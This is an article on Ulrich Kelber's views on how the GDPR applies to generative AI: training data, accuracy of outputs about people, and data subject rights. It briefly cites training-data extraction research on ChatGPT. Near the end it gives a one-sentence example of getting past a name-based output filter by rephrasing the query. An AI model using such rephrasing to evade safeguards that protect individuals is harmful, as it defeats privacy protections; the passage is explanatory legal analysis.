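# Ulrich Kelber on generative AI and the GDPR: training data, accuracy and individual rights

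## Kelber's office and what the GDPR asks of a language model

Ulrich Kelber (born 1968) is a German computer scientist and former politician who was Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information from January 2019 until July 2024. The German abbreviation BfDI refers to both the commissioner and the authority the commissioner runs. Kelber was in office when OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. European authorities then had to work out whether such a service complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, which has applied since 2018. Kelber commented on this as a regulator with wide expertise but rather little direct power over the companies.

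### Career and successors

Kelber studied computer science and biology in Bonn and worked in IT until 2002. He sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, for the Social Democrats (SPD) from 2000 until he became commissioner, and was a junior minister for justice and consumer protection for four of those years. He had dealt with AI policy before ChatGPT was released. In the BfDI's annual report for 2023, *32. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2024), he recalls taking part in the German Data Ethics Commission. In 2019 the commission proposed grading AI systems by risk, in a scheme similar to the one in the EU's AI Act.

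Kelber's five-year term ended in January 2024. His own party did not want to support him for another, and a stalemate of several months followed, according to *Federal Data Protection Commissioner announces resignation* by heise, a German technology news site. He stayed on for six more months (heise, *BfDI Kelber*), and the post then stood vacant (BfDI, *Press pictures*). On 3 September 2024, the BfDI (2024) announced that the Federal President had appointed Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor, to the post that day.

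Specht-Riemenschneider gave up the office for health reasons after about two years. On 25 June 2026 the Bundestag elected another law professor, Moritz Hennemann, to replace her by 391 votes to 122, with 77 abstentions (Dachwitz, *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*, 2026). Hennemann took up the post on 1 October, according to Stiftung Datenschutz's weekly digest, *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026).

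Kelber had to take his positions under the GDPR as it stood, but both of his successors have favoured changing the law on AI training. In the BfDI's annual report for 2024, Specht-Riemenschneider asked the legislature to create a specific legal basis for it. Hennemann told a press conference on 6 October 2026 that he hoped GDPR reform would remove legal uncertainty about training (Dachwitz, 2026, *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*).

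### What the BfDI supervises

The BfDI supervises federal public bodies, from ministries to the intelligence services, along with telecommunications and postal companies. Its annual report for 2023 covers inspections of the Federal Central Tax Office, the embassy in Dakar, messenger services, and telecoms and postal providers. Besides supervision, the commissioner advises policymakers and informs the public (University of Freiburg, *Prof. Dr Moritz Hennemann has been elected the new Federal Commissioner*, 2026). Kelber answered a Bundestag committee's questions on generative AI in his advisory role.

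Germany has 18 data protection authorities: the BfDI and 17 in the 16 states, because Bavaria has separate ones for the public and private sectors. Most private companies, such as banks and software firms, answer to the authority of the state where they are based. The 18 authorities coordinate in a conference called the DSK. In the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR.

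Kelber's jurisdiction covered the federal government's use of Facebook, but the Irish authority was responsible for Facebook itself because the company's European headquarters was in Dublin. Kelber held that federal bodies could not lawfully run Facebook pages, and in February 2023 he issued a formal decision to that effect, which then went to an administrative court.

The same division applies to chatbots. The BfDI checks a federal ministry that uses one, while Hamburg's authority checks a shipping company based there. Kelber spoke about a possible block of ChatGPT in Germany, but the decision would not simply have been his.

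In the annual report, Kelber proposed his office as Germany's national supervisor under the AI Act and warned against splitting up such an important task. The debate over the office's role has since widened, and the federal government now wants to move the supervision of businesses to the BfDI. Hennemann considers this sensible if the office grows accordingly. Dachwitz reports that the states and their authorities reject the plan and would rather improve the present structure.

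### How personal data pass through a language model

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. ChatGPT runs on such models. Kelber often used the broader term "foundation model", which means a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can use to build many applications.

The GDPR applies when someone processes personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whether true or false. Processing covers nearly anything done with the data, including collecting, storing, sorting and deleting. The law still applies to personal data on a public web page. Whoever decides why and how the processing happens is the controller and is responsible for it. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties.

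Kelber held that these rules apply from the first processing of personal data to develop, train or use an AI system of any kind. He stated this view in BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), his written answers to the Bundestag's digital committee. The Global Privacy Assembly, a body of more than 130 data protection authorities, took the same position in October 2023. Its resolution calls for a suitable legal basis in every phase of a generative system's life, and Kelber endorsed its appeal to developers in the annual report. His written statement discusses the phases only briefly, where the committee's questions raised them.

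The developer of a language model collects web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. This text contains a lot of personal data, because people write about themselves and each other. The developer therefore needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests.

Most of these legal bases fit badly. A developer cannot get consent from everyone who appears on the web and has no contract with them. A private company therefore usually relies on legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f). It must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Article 9 also prohibits processing information on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things, unless a listed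 exception applies, and a broad crawl of the web will collect a lot of this information.

Under Article 14, a controller that obtains someone's data from another source must also tell that person, normally within a month, who the controller is, what kinds of data it holds, and why. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can be excused from doing so, but it must still protect people's interests, for instance by publishing the information.

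**Filtering.** Next the developer removes duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. Personal data are easiest to remove at this stage because they are still ordinary text that a program can search. Under the data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c), a controller may use only the data it needs for its purpose. Filters work well on data with a fixed format, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers. They work less well on a sentence like "my neighbour at number 12 has just left the clinic", which may identify someone without naming them.

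Kelber mentioned filtering as a technical means of keeping children's data out of models. He also wrote that the choice of training sources influences what a system later produces, so one can regard that choice as an implicit form of content moderation.

**Training.** The developer's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions it adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens that really came next become more likely. In symbols, training lowers the quantity

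$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual token $x_t$. Suppose the text reads "Ulrich Kelber was born in Bamberg", and treat "Bamberg" as one token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.2, this position adds about 1.61 to the total; at 0.9 it adds only about 0.11. Training pushes the weights in the second direction.

After training, the weights contain no entry for Kelber that anyone could open and edit. What the model learned about him is spread across numbers that it also uses to produce many other sentences. Yet it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data word for word, particularly ones that occurred often. Memorisation is a model's retention of such passages in a form that can be extracted.

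Training on personal data is also processing, so it needs its own legal basis. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), a controller that collected data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. This matters when a company wants to train a model on its customers' old messages, or a chatbot provider wants to train its next model on users' conversations.

**Prompting.** Users enter new personal data in their prompts, both their own and other people's. An employee who pastes in a customer's complaint to get a draft reply is processing the customer's data. Kelber said that employees need a legal basis for this too, and that employers have to train them. He thought the risk was greater because companies were building generative AI into word processors and search engines, where it takes almost no effort to use. A service that searches the web before it answers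 also brings in personal data that may not have been in the training set.

Under Article 13, a controller that collects data directly from a person must inform them at the moment of collection. A chatbot provider can do this fairly easily for its users, who deal with it directly, but it has no such contact with the people they write about.

The system writes an answer by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Personal data can appear in the answer when it repeats a memorised passage, restates something from the prompt, or makes a statement that no source contained. For a little-known person, the model might assign about 5 per cent probability to each of twenty possible birthplaces. The system still picks one, and the resulting sentence reads as smoothly as a true one.

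The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data correct and to correct or erase what is wrong. A birthplace invented by a language model is still information about a person, so being false does not exempt it from the GDPR.

Data subject rights are a person's rights over data about them, and they apply throughout. Access (Article 15) lets people find out whether a controller processes data about them and obtain a copy. Rectification (Article 16) lets them have errors corrected. Erasure (Article 17) lets them have data deleted on certain grounds, for instance because the processing was unlawful. The controller normally has one month to respond. These rights work well enough for a customer database, where a clerk can find a person's record and change it, but it is much less clear how to apply them to a language model's weights.

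It can also be unclear which company a person should ask, since one may have trained the model while another runs the chatbot the person used. Kelber addressed this problem in his written statement. He wanted the company running the chatbot to be able to fulfil people's rights.

### The record

Kelber's own writing and remarks carry a different weight from his office's publications or texts adopted by a committee. The annual report is a borderline case. Kelber signed the introduction, and the chapters also use the first person ("I"), but he had more than 320 staff, so the chapters are best read as his office's position, issued in his name.

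- **April 2023:** remarks to the press about a possible block of ChatGPT, following the Italian authority's temporary ban. These come to readers by way of journalists.
- **22 May 2023:** the written statement to the Bundestag. It is in the first person throughout, so these are Kelber's own words. He declined seven of the committee's 18 questions as outside his remit, and the nine pages name neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT.
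- **24 May 2023:** the hearing itself, with Kelber's spoken answers in the transcript.
- **June 2023:** two international bodies. The Berlin Group, a working group on data protection and technology, chose generative AI as a new topic at a meeting Kelber chaired, according to BfDI's *Joint statement on Berlin Group* (2023); his words in that document are not about AI. On 21 June the data protection authorities of the G7 countries issued a joint statement on generative AI, to which his staff contributed.
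- **20 October 2023:** the Global Privacy Assembly's resolution, a collective text that his staff helped to write.
- **20 March 2024:** the annual report for 2023.
- **Around the end of June 2024:** a farewell article on data policy, in Kelber's own words. As heise recounts it, he insisted that fashionable ideas such as "data sovereignty" cannot replace purpose limitation and data minimisation. The account does not mention AI.

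## Training data: when its use is lawful and what must be disclosed

In his written statement of May 2023, *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (BfDI, 2023), Kelber states that the GDPR applies from the first processing of personal data. A company that scrapes personal data from the web in March for a chatbot it plans to release in December must therefore comply from March, even if it drops the project in May. This holds whether or not the finished model still contains personal data, which is a separate dispute.

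Kelber applied the rule to general-purpose AI and to the foundation models underneath it. A developer therefore can't treat its model as a neutral component and leave data protection to whoever builds the application. But he saw a case for giving foundation models their own rules in the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. Data protection law already distinguishes controllers from processors, so that each party has duties it can fulfil. He thought the AI Act could divide duties similarly, avoiding gaps in responsibility between the model's developer and the companies that build on it.

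### What developers should disclose

Kelber wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data and how they had pre-selected it. One reason was that the data shape a model's "world view". Anyone planning to use a model should check which sources went into it and which did not, which is impossible if the developer keeps them secret. He wanted the law to state exactly who had to provide the information.

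Kelber returned to disclosure when the committee asked about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He doubted that the pause would achieve much, and he disagreed that AI systems cannot be reliably controlled. But he supported the letter's demands for transparency and for liability when AI causes damage. He wrote that those responsible for developing AI systems should disclose their datasets and documentation. He also wanted clear responsibilities for foundation models, backed by sanctions.

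This kind of disclosure does not replace the individual notice under Article 14 GDPR. People can learn from a list of sources that a forum is in the training set, but not what a company holds about them. In a second statement to the Bundestag's digital committee, BfDI's *Innovative Datenpolitik* (2024), Kelber argued that one of the GDPR's faults was that the duties to inform people when their data is collected had become impracticably bureaucratic. He did not say there what should replace them.

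### Children and sensitive data

Kelber's firmest demand was that minors' personal data should, as a rule, stay out of generative AI systems. He argued that children often don't see the risks, often can't exercise their rights effectively, and can give only limited consent under the GDPR. He said developers were responsible for keeping the data out and suggested filtering the training data. They should also credibly show how they had ensured that the model contained no minors' data.

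That last requirement is hard to meet. A forum post rarely gives its author's age, and a parent's post about a child's first day at school contains a minor's data even though an adult wrote it. A developer could exclude school websites and youth forums and remove sentences that state a young age, but it could hardly prove that no minors' data remained. Kelber asked for a credible account, which is a lower standard than proof, but he did not specify how much lower.

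Kelber proposed a label on which developers would have to state, in a standard form, which uses they expected for the model and which they ruled out. He thought this especially important where a use might involve the special categories of data in Article 9, such as health data, or data on criminal convictions under Article 10. The label would help a hospital or an insurer choose a model, but it would not make it lawful to collect health data from the web.

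### The legal basis Kelber did not name

In his 2023 statement, Kelber told the Bundestag that the GDPR applied to training, but he did not specify which of the six legal bases in Article 6 a developer could use to scrape the web or train a model. The German word for "legal basis" appears only once in the statement, in the passage on employees who use generative AI at work.

The international texts from that year don't fill the gap. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) lists legal authority for processing as an area of concern, particularly for children's data. This concern covers training datasets, users' interactions and the content generated by the tools. Describing the statement in its annual report for 2023, the BfDI stresses that AI is not a law-free zone.

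The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), which Kelber's office co-sponsored, is more demanding. It requires systems to have a legal basis "even when personal data is publicly accessible". Developers may train on personal data only if the system's purpose requires it, and only after a formal assessment of the privacy risks. They should also document the sources of their datasets, the legal authority and licences that cover them, and how the data was filtered. This is close to what Kelber had asked for in May.

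The assembly did not specify which legal basis would be sufficient, and it could hardly have done so when its members work under so many different laws. Kelber counted the resolution as a particular success. He wrote in the annual report that he was working tirelessly for models that comply with data protection law, but the report's discussion of generative AI doesn't specify a legal basis either. Neither does his June 2024 statement, in which he argued that the GDPR already permits innovative uses of data if companies take suitable technical and organisational measures, and that nobody should lower its standards.

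### The legitimate interests test, applied to a forum post

Europe's authorities gave a fuller answer in December 2024, five months after Kelber left office. The Irish authority had asked the EDPB how developers could justify training, and the board replied with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board accepted that legitimate interests can cover developing an AI model if the developer passes a three-step test. The test is the EDPB's application of existing case law and should not be credited to Kelber.

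In a hypothetical case, a woman asks on an open gardening forum in 2015 how to build raised beds. She posts under her full name and mentions that she teaches at a primary school in Kassel and hasn't been able to kneel since her hip operation. In 2026, a company she has never heard of scrapes the forum to train a chatbot.

The company first needs a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly articulated, and real and present. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example, so the company should have little trouble meeting this requirement. Only storing posts in case a use turned up later would be harder to justify, because a speculative interest does not count.

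The scraping must also be necessary, which means that it serves the purpose and that the company has no less intrusive way of achieving it just as effectively. If a model that involved no personal data would do, the processing is unnecessary. The woman's post is useful because it shows how people ask for advice and what they say about raised beds, and none of this depends on her name or her school. The company could replace such details with invented ones, a measure the EDPB thinks may suit language models particularly well. Authorities should also ask whether the amount of personal data is proportionate. Developers can answer that models generally improve with more text, and a regulator will find it hard to say how much is necessary.

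The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the woman's. She has an interest in controlling what happens to her data, and the EDPB warns that indiscriminate scraping can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. Much depends on what she could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include whether the post was public, what kind of site it was on, what privacy settings the site offered, whether she has any relationship with the company, and whether she knows the post is still online. A line in the company's privacy policy, which she would have had no reason to read, would not settle what she could reasonably expect.

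If the balance tips against the company, extra safeguards may restore it. The EDPB's examples include:

- skipping websites that object to scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what to leave alone
- leaving out sites on particularly sensitive subjects
- waiting for a time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights
- offering an unconditional opt-out before the processing begins.

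Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards. The company must also respect the right to object under Article 21, and it may skip the individual notices required by Article 14 only if it fully meets the conditions for the exception.

The EDPB leaves national authorities to decide each case. With the name and school removed and an opt-out in place, the gardening post would probably pass the balancing step, but the same words in a members-only support group for patients probably would not. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird report that organisations welcomed the confirmation of legitimate interests but had hoped for practical solutions.

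### Consent and expectations

The main argument for relying on legitimate interests is that consent cannot work at this scale. To ask everyone, the developer would have to identify people who write under pseudonyms and find everyone's address, which would mean collecting more personal data. People may also withdraw consent at any time, and a developer can't easily remove one person's post from a trained model.

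This is a good argument against requiring consent, but it doesn't show that scraping is lawful. The GDPR doesn't guarantee a company a legal basis for whatever it wants to do. If consent is impossible and the balancing test fails, the company may not use the data.

Critics think the test fails, because people who wrote for a forum could not expect a company to train a chatbot on their words. They can point to a July 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, cited by the EDPB, on whether Meta, the owner of Facebook, could use data about its users' activity to improve its products. The court found it "doubtful" that this aim could override the users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its impact, and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. Those users at least had accounts with Meta, while the woman in Kassel has no relationship with the company that scraped her post.

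Developers can reply that Recital 47 of the GDPR, which explains the test, refers to what people can expect when the controller collects the data. The company collected the post in 2026, when almost everyone was familiar with chatbots, not in 2015. This reply helps much more with recent posts by people who know how AI companies work than with posts their authors have forgotten. Expectations are also only one factor in the balance, so the critics' argument is strong against careless scraping but weaker against a developer who filters, masks names and respects objections.

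Article 9 is a bigger obstacle. The EDPB expressly left it out of its analysis, but recalled another passage of the 2023 judgment. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item that no exception covers. One exception applies to data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The woman arguably did this when she chose to mention her hip operation on an open forum. But if another user wrote about a neighbour's depression, this exception would not apply, because the neighbour did not make the information public. Read literally, the judgment would make almost any broad crawl of the web unlawful.

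### The Meta ruling and the Digital Omnibus

The Higher Regional Court in Cologne took a more lenient view on 23 May 2025, when it refused an injunction to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia had applied for the injunction after Meta announced its plan. The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis and saw no milder way for Meta to reach its goal equally effectively. In weighing the interests, it counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. The court also read Article 9 narrowly, holding that when sensitive data about third parties ends up in the training set without being targeted, the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal.

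The ruling is of limited help to developers. The court decided in summary proceedings after a provisional examination, and the case concerned a company that could inform its own users and offer them an objection form. A company that scrapes other people's websites usually can't do either. Meta's restriction to adult accounts only partly meets Kelber's demand on minors, because adults post a lot about their children.

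In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules. It would add an article to the GDPR confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh people's interests, especially those of children, and give everyone an unconditional right to object. The package would also create an exception from Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to avoid them. Developers would have to remove such data when they found them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's answers.

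Hennemann hopes that reform will bring legal certainty, but data protection authorities elsewhere have remained wary. The Global Privacy Assembly adopted a further text on training data on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly adopted Resolution on collection, use and disclosure* (2025). In its *Resolution on the Collection, Use and Disclosure of Personal Data* (2025), the members expressed concern about training without an appropriate legal basis and about companies that extract personal data from existing models.

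Kelber made all his statements as commissioner before the Omnibus, but it can be roughly compared with the reforms he listed in 2024. He wanted faster cooperation between authorities, better rules on profiling and automated decisions, and liability for manufacturers, but did not list a new legal ground for AI training. The Omnibus's article on legitimate interests would mostly confirm what the EDPB had already accepted, so it does not necessarily conflict with his demand that the GDPR's standards not be lowered. Its exception for sensitive data is harder to reconcile with that demand, because it would permit something that the GDPR forbids, as the Court of Justice reads it.

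### What the AI Act now makes public

Kelber got much of what he wanted on disclosure. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines since August 2026.

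Under the Commission's template, providers must list the main public and licensed datasets and state whether they used customer or synthetic data. For scraped material, large providers must list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content scraped. They must also describe how they respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content. These disclosures cover part of the pre-selection Kelber wanted to see, but not every filter that may shape a model's outlook.

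The template does not require providers to show that they kept minors' data out. Information on a model's intended uses goes mainly to the companies that build on it, so the Act has no public label of the kind Kelber proposed. The summary would also be of little use to the woman in Kassel, because a small gardening forum would be unlikely to make the top 10 per cent. She could read all of it without learning that a company had trained its chatbot on her post.

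## False statements about people, and the rights to see, correct and delete data

At the Bundestag hearing on 24 May 2023, Kelber told the committee that he had asked ChatGPT for his own CV. He said it got his current job right but almost everything else wrong, with plenty of invented detail (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung*, 2023). ChatGPT described him as a lawyer who had been an assistant at a university chair, when he is a computer scientist who had worked at an AI research institute.

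He found this ridiculous in his own case, but asked what would happen if such a CV turned up when someone applied for a job, a flat or an insurance policy. He expected that data protection law and AI rules would not be enough, and that legislators would have to deal with many of these cases in laws specific to each field.

The mistakes are typical of a program that picks likely text. The probability of a whole CV is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

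$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Many German officials who work on legislation are lawyers, and much of the text about Kelber concerns the law. Suppose that after "Kelber studied" the model gives "law" a probability of 0.5 and "computer science" 0.3. If the system picks "law", every later token depends on that choice, and a job at a university chair becomes more likely than one at an AI institute. One wrong pick can therefore produce an entire false career, with details consistent enough to look researched. The output probably gave his current job correctly because so many news reports mention it next to his name.

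Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If a CV contains ten details and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 per cent. A chatbot that searches the web first would probably do better on Kelber, whose official biography is easy to find, but many job applicants have no such page.

### Whether an invented CV breaches the accuracy principle

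Article 5(1)(d) GDPR requires a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify personal data that are inaccurate in light of the purpose of the processing. The CV is false information about Kelber, so the argument is about that purpose and which steps are reasonable. Kelber did not tell the committee that the CV broke the law.

A developer can argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce text, not to state facts. That argument is reasonable for a short story in which Kelber defends a client in court. It is much weaker when someone asks for his CV, and hardly holds when a landlord uses the answer to choose a tenant. The developer has a better argument that it took reasonable steps, because the GDPR does not require developers to prevent every error. But it will struggle to defend doing nothing once it knows about a specific error.

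Developers also warn users that chatbots make mistakes. In a May 2024 report, the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT found that such measures helped users avoid misreading the output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). CPO Magazine reported that the taskforce thought users were likely to take the output as factually correct despite the disclaimers. The law firm William Fry notes in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* that these were only "preliminary views". The taskforce did not decide any individual's complaint.

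In his written statement, Kelber had noted another problem that warnings don't solve. He wrote that some hallucinations damage people's reputations, and that such content can do harm even if it is detected quickly.

### The complaints against OpenAI

noyb, a data protection organisation in Vienna, has tested the accuracy principle in two complaints. It filed the first in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, who was in fact its co-founder Max Schrems, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him. Nordot carried a report that OpenAI had said it could not correct the data, and that noyb also accused it of failing to disclose the data it processed, their sources and their recipients.

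The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. The case went to the Irish authority, which passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, listed it as still pending 19 months after filing.

The second complaint concerns a much worse error. ChatGPT produced a false answer in which Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, relying on Article 5(1)(d). It wants OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples). Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* quotes noyb's view that a disclaimer cannot be used to avoid the duty of accuracy.

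OpenAI has since updated its model, and the chatbot no longer makes the claim about Holmen. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports noyb's argument that the false information may still be in the training data. That is possible, but a model can also produce a false sentence that was in none of its training texts, in which case the training data contains nothing false to remove. This complaint has gone to the Irish authority too, and noyb still listed it as pending about ten months after filing. Neither case had yet produced a ruling on whether OpenAI must correct what its model generates.

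### Kelber's scheme for the supply chain

Schrems and Holmen knew whom to complain about because OpenAI both trains the models and runs ChatGPT. But often one company trains a foundation model and hundreds of others build services on it. In answer 14 of his written statement, Kelber proposed that the party visible to the person, often not the developer, must be able to ensure that people can exercise their rights. He said the developer must implement and document the processes this requires, and that its responsibility should include suitable measures for applying data subject rights to the foundation model.

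Otherwise, he warned, people might have to direct complaints and access requests to every present and future operator of the same model. Someone who finds a false CV in one company's chatbot cannot know which other companies use the model or will use it in the future. He wanted similar rules for other generative AI systems.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, had compared a foundation model to clay and wanted liability for the supplier of the clay, for whoever makes a vase from it and for the user. At the hearing, Kelber welcomed settling liability this way, "unlike in data protection law", where in his words everything sticks with the last in the food chain.

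This is only partly true for language models. A developer that trains on personal data is a controller for the training. But it may have no GDPR duties for an answer that the finished model produces in another company's service, which is where a false CV harms the person it describes. Kelber's scheme would also make that company responsible for dealing with the person, but it would require the developer to provide the means.

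### Correcting the CV at a recruitment agency

Suppose Kelber applies for a job through a recruitment agency that runs a chatbot on another company's model. When a recruiter asks the chatbot about him, it produces the lawyer's CV.

If Kelber requests access to his data, the agency can give him the recruiter's prompt, the answer and whatever it saved in his file. The agency has never held the training data, so under his scheme it would use the developer's process to answer the rest of the request.

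A developer may be able to find little of the training data about a person, as a Dutch case shows. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model, and later complained about the response. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data had no index by person. It could search for a verified identifier such as an e-mail address, and it found no match for this person's address. But that kind of search would miss passages about them that didn't include the identifier. The complainant had objected that the system did not make access easy, but did not reply when the authority asked whether they were dissatisfied with the outcome. The authority treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed the case in May 2025 without ruling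 on whether such a search satisfies Article 15.

A search of the training data for Kelber's name would find plenty of text, but it might not explain why the system called him a lawyer, since perhaps no page ever did. Searching the weights would be even harder, because nobody can read facts about his career directly from them. The developer could prompt the model many times, but then it could not easily separate what the model had retained from what the system had made up.

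**Rectification.** The agency can correct the file and must normally tell anyone who received the false version. It can also give the chatbot his real CV to draw on whenever someone asks about him. The training set may contain nothing to rectify, for the same reason that a search of it may find nothing.

HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models und personenbezogene Daten*, a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that nobody can selectively adjust a model's weights without endangering the whole model. Its evidence is an experiment by Anthropic, an American AI company, which altered the internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until a chatbot's answers were all about the bridge. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic changed the feature so strongly to make the effect visible, and the experiment does not rule out a smaller, more careful correction.

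In response to an erasure request, the agency can delete the answer and the log, unless it has a legal reason to keep them. The developer can remove texts about Kelber from the training set before it trains the next model. In the Dutch case, OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. These measures don't change the model already in use. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model, but it is not yet reliable.

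In the summer of 2025 the BfDI, by then under Specht-Riemenschneider, asked companies, researchers and others how they handled such requests. Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results for the office in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026). Of the replies, 76 per cent favoured system-level measures, meaning those applied to inputs and outputs, and only 4 per cent considered unlearning applicable. One respondent pointed out that even if a developer removed every official picture of Mickey Mouse, the model would probably still have the concept, because so many copies and references would remain. According to the presentation, filters and similar measures treat the symptoms but are the only practical option at present.

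A filter can stop the chatbot from answering questions about Ulrich Kelber, but it would also block true statements about a former public official and about anyone else with the same name. A recruiter could get past a simple name filter by asking about "Germany's data protection commissioner in 2023". The agency also has to keep his name on a list to run the filter, which protects him only at this agency and not at other companies that use the model. Kelber's scheme addresses this last weakness, because a developer could pass the correction or the block on to all its customers.

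Retraining is more thorough but costs far more. Bortnikov and Gosten mention that Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. If texts about Kelber made up a million of them, the developer would have to repeat the whole training to remove one fifteen-millionth of the data. It might handle thousands of such requests together when it trains its next model, but it could hardly do so within the month that the GDPR normally allows for a response. Copies that other companies have already downloaded would remain unchanged.

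Retraining might not even help with the CV, because a model trained on less text about Kelber could produce more false details about him than before. Erasure suits a person who wants true information to disappear, but someone with a false CV may be better off if the developer adds good sources.

### Whether a model contains personal data

The rights of access, rectification and erasure apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's authority said they do not in a July 2024 paper, published as a contribution to the debate. It concluded that storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, that people can't exercise their rights against the model itself, and that the accuracy principle doesn't apply to it. These rights do cover a chatbot's input and output, so the agency would still have to deal with Kelber's requests about his false CV.

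The authority's first argument is about tokens, the fragments into which a model breaks text. In its example, the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model stores only numerical relations between such fragments. In the authority's view, the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü" is information about language, not about Mia Müller. It contrasts this with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because their function is to point to a particular person or that person's property.

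This argument is not enough, because an ordinary text file also stores a name as small units, and no single letter in it is about anyone. The deciding factor is whether someone can recover the complete information. If a model gives "Bamberg" a probability of 0.9 after "Ulrich Kelber was born in", that seems to be information about Kelber as well as about the German language.

The authority's second argument is more serious. Under the court's case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means that do not take disproportionate time, money and labour. HmbBfDI says that extracting training data usually takes a deliberate attack, that attackers need the original data to check their results, and that German law may forbid bypassing a developer's safeguards. It adds that a model can produce matching text by chance.

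Research on memorisation makes this hard to maintain as a general rule. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that models reproduce more of their training data the larger they are and the more often a passage occurs in the data. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT for about 200 dollars in queries. Hamburg's authority replies that this sum leaves out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of data. That is a fair point about how hard it is to prove memorisation, but a person whose phone number appears in an answer can recognise it without making that comparison.

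The CV ChatGPT wrote for Kelber is a small piece of evidence against the Hamburg authority's position. If he did not mention his job in the prompt, ChatGPT produced "Federal Commissioner for Data Protection" in response to an ordinary question, and a title that specific is not plausibly a coincidence. The authority has a better case on the invented part, since the description of him as a lawyer may not have existed anywhere until ChatGPT wrote it.

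In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB held that authorities must assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Some models could pass this test, but the developer has to show that its model does.

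The BfDI's consultation found no agreement either. More than half of the 30 replies it evaluated came from business. A sixth held that language models are always anonymous, a sixth that they never are, and two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment. Bortnikov and Gosten note that the first position contradicts the EDPB's opinion. The risk that someone could extract personal data was real or high according to 37 per cent, and low according to 27 per cent. These figures reflect the opinions of organisations that chose to reply, so they are weak evidence of how much personal data models retain.

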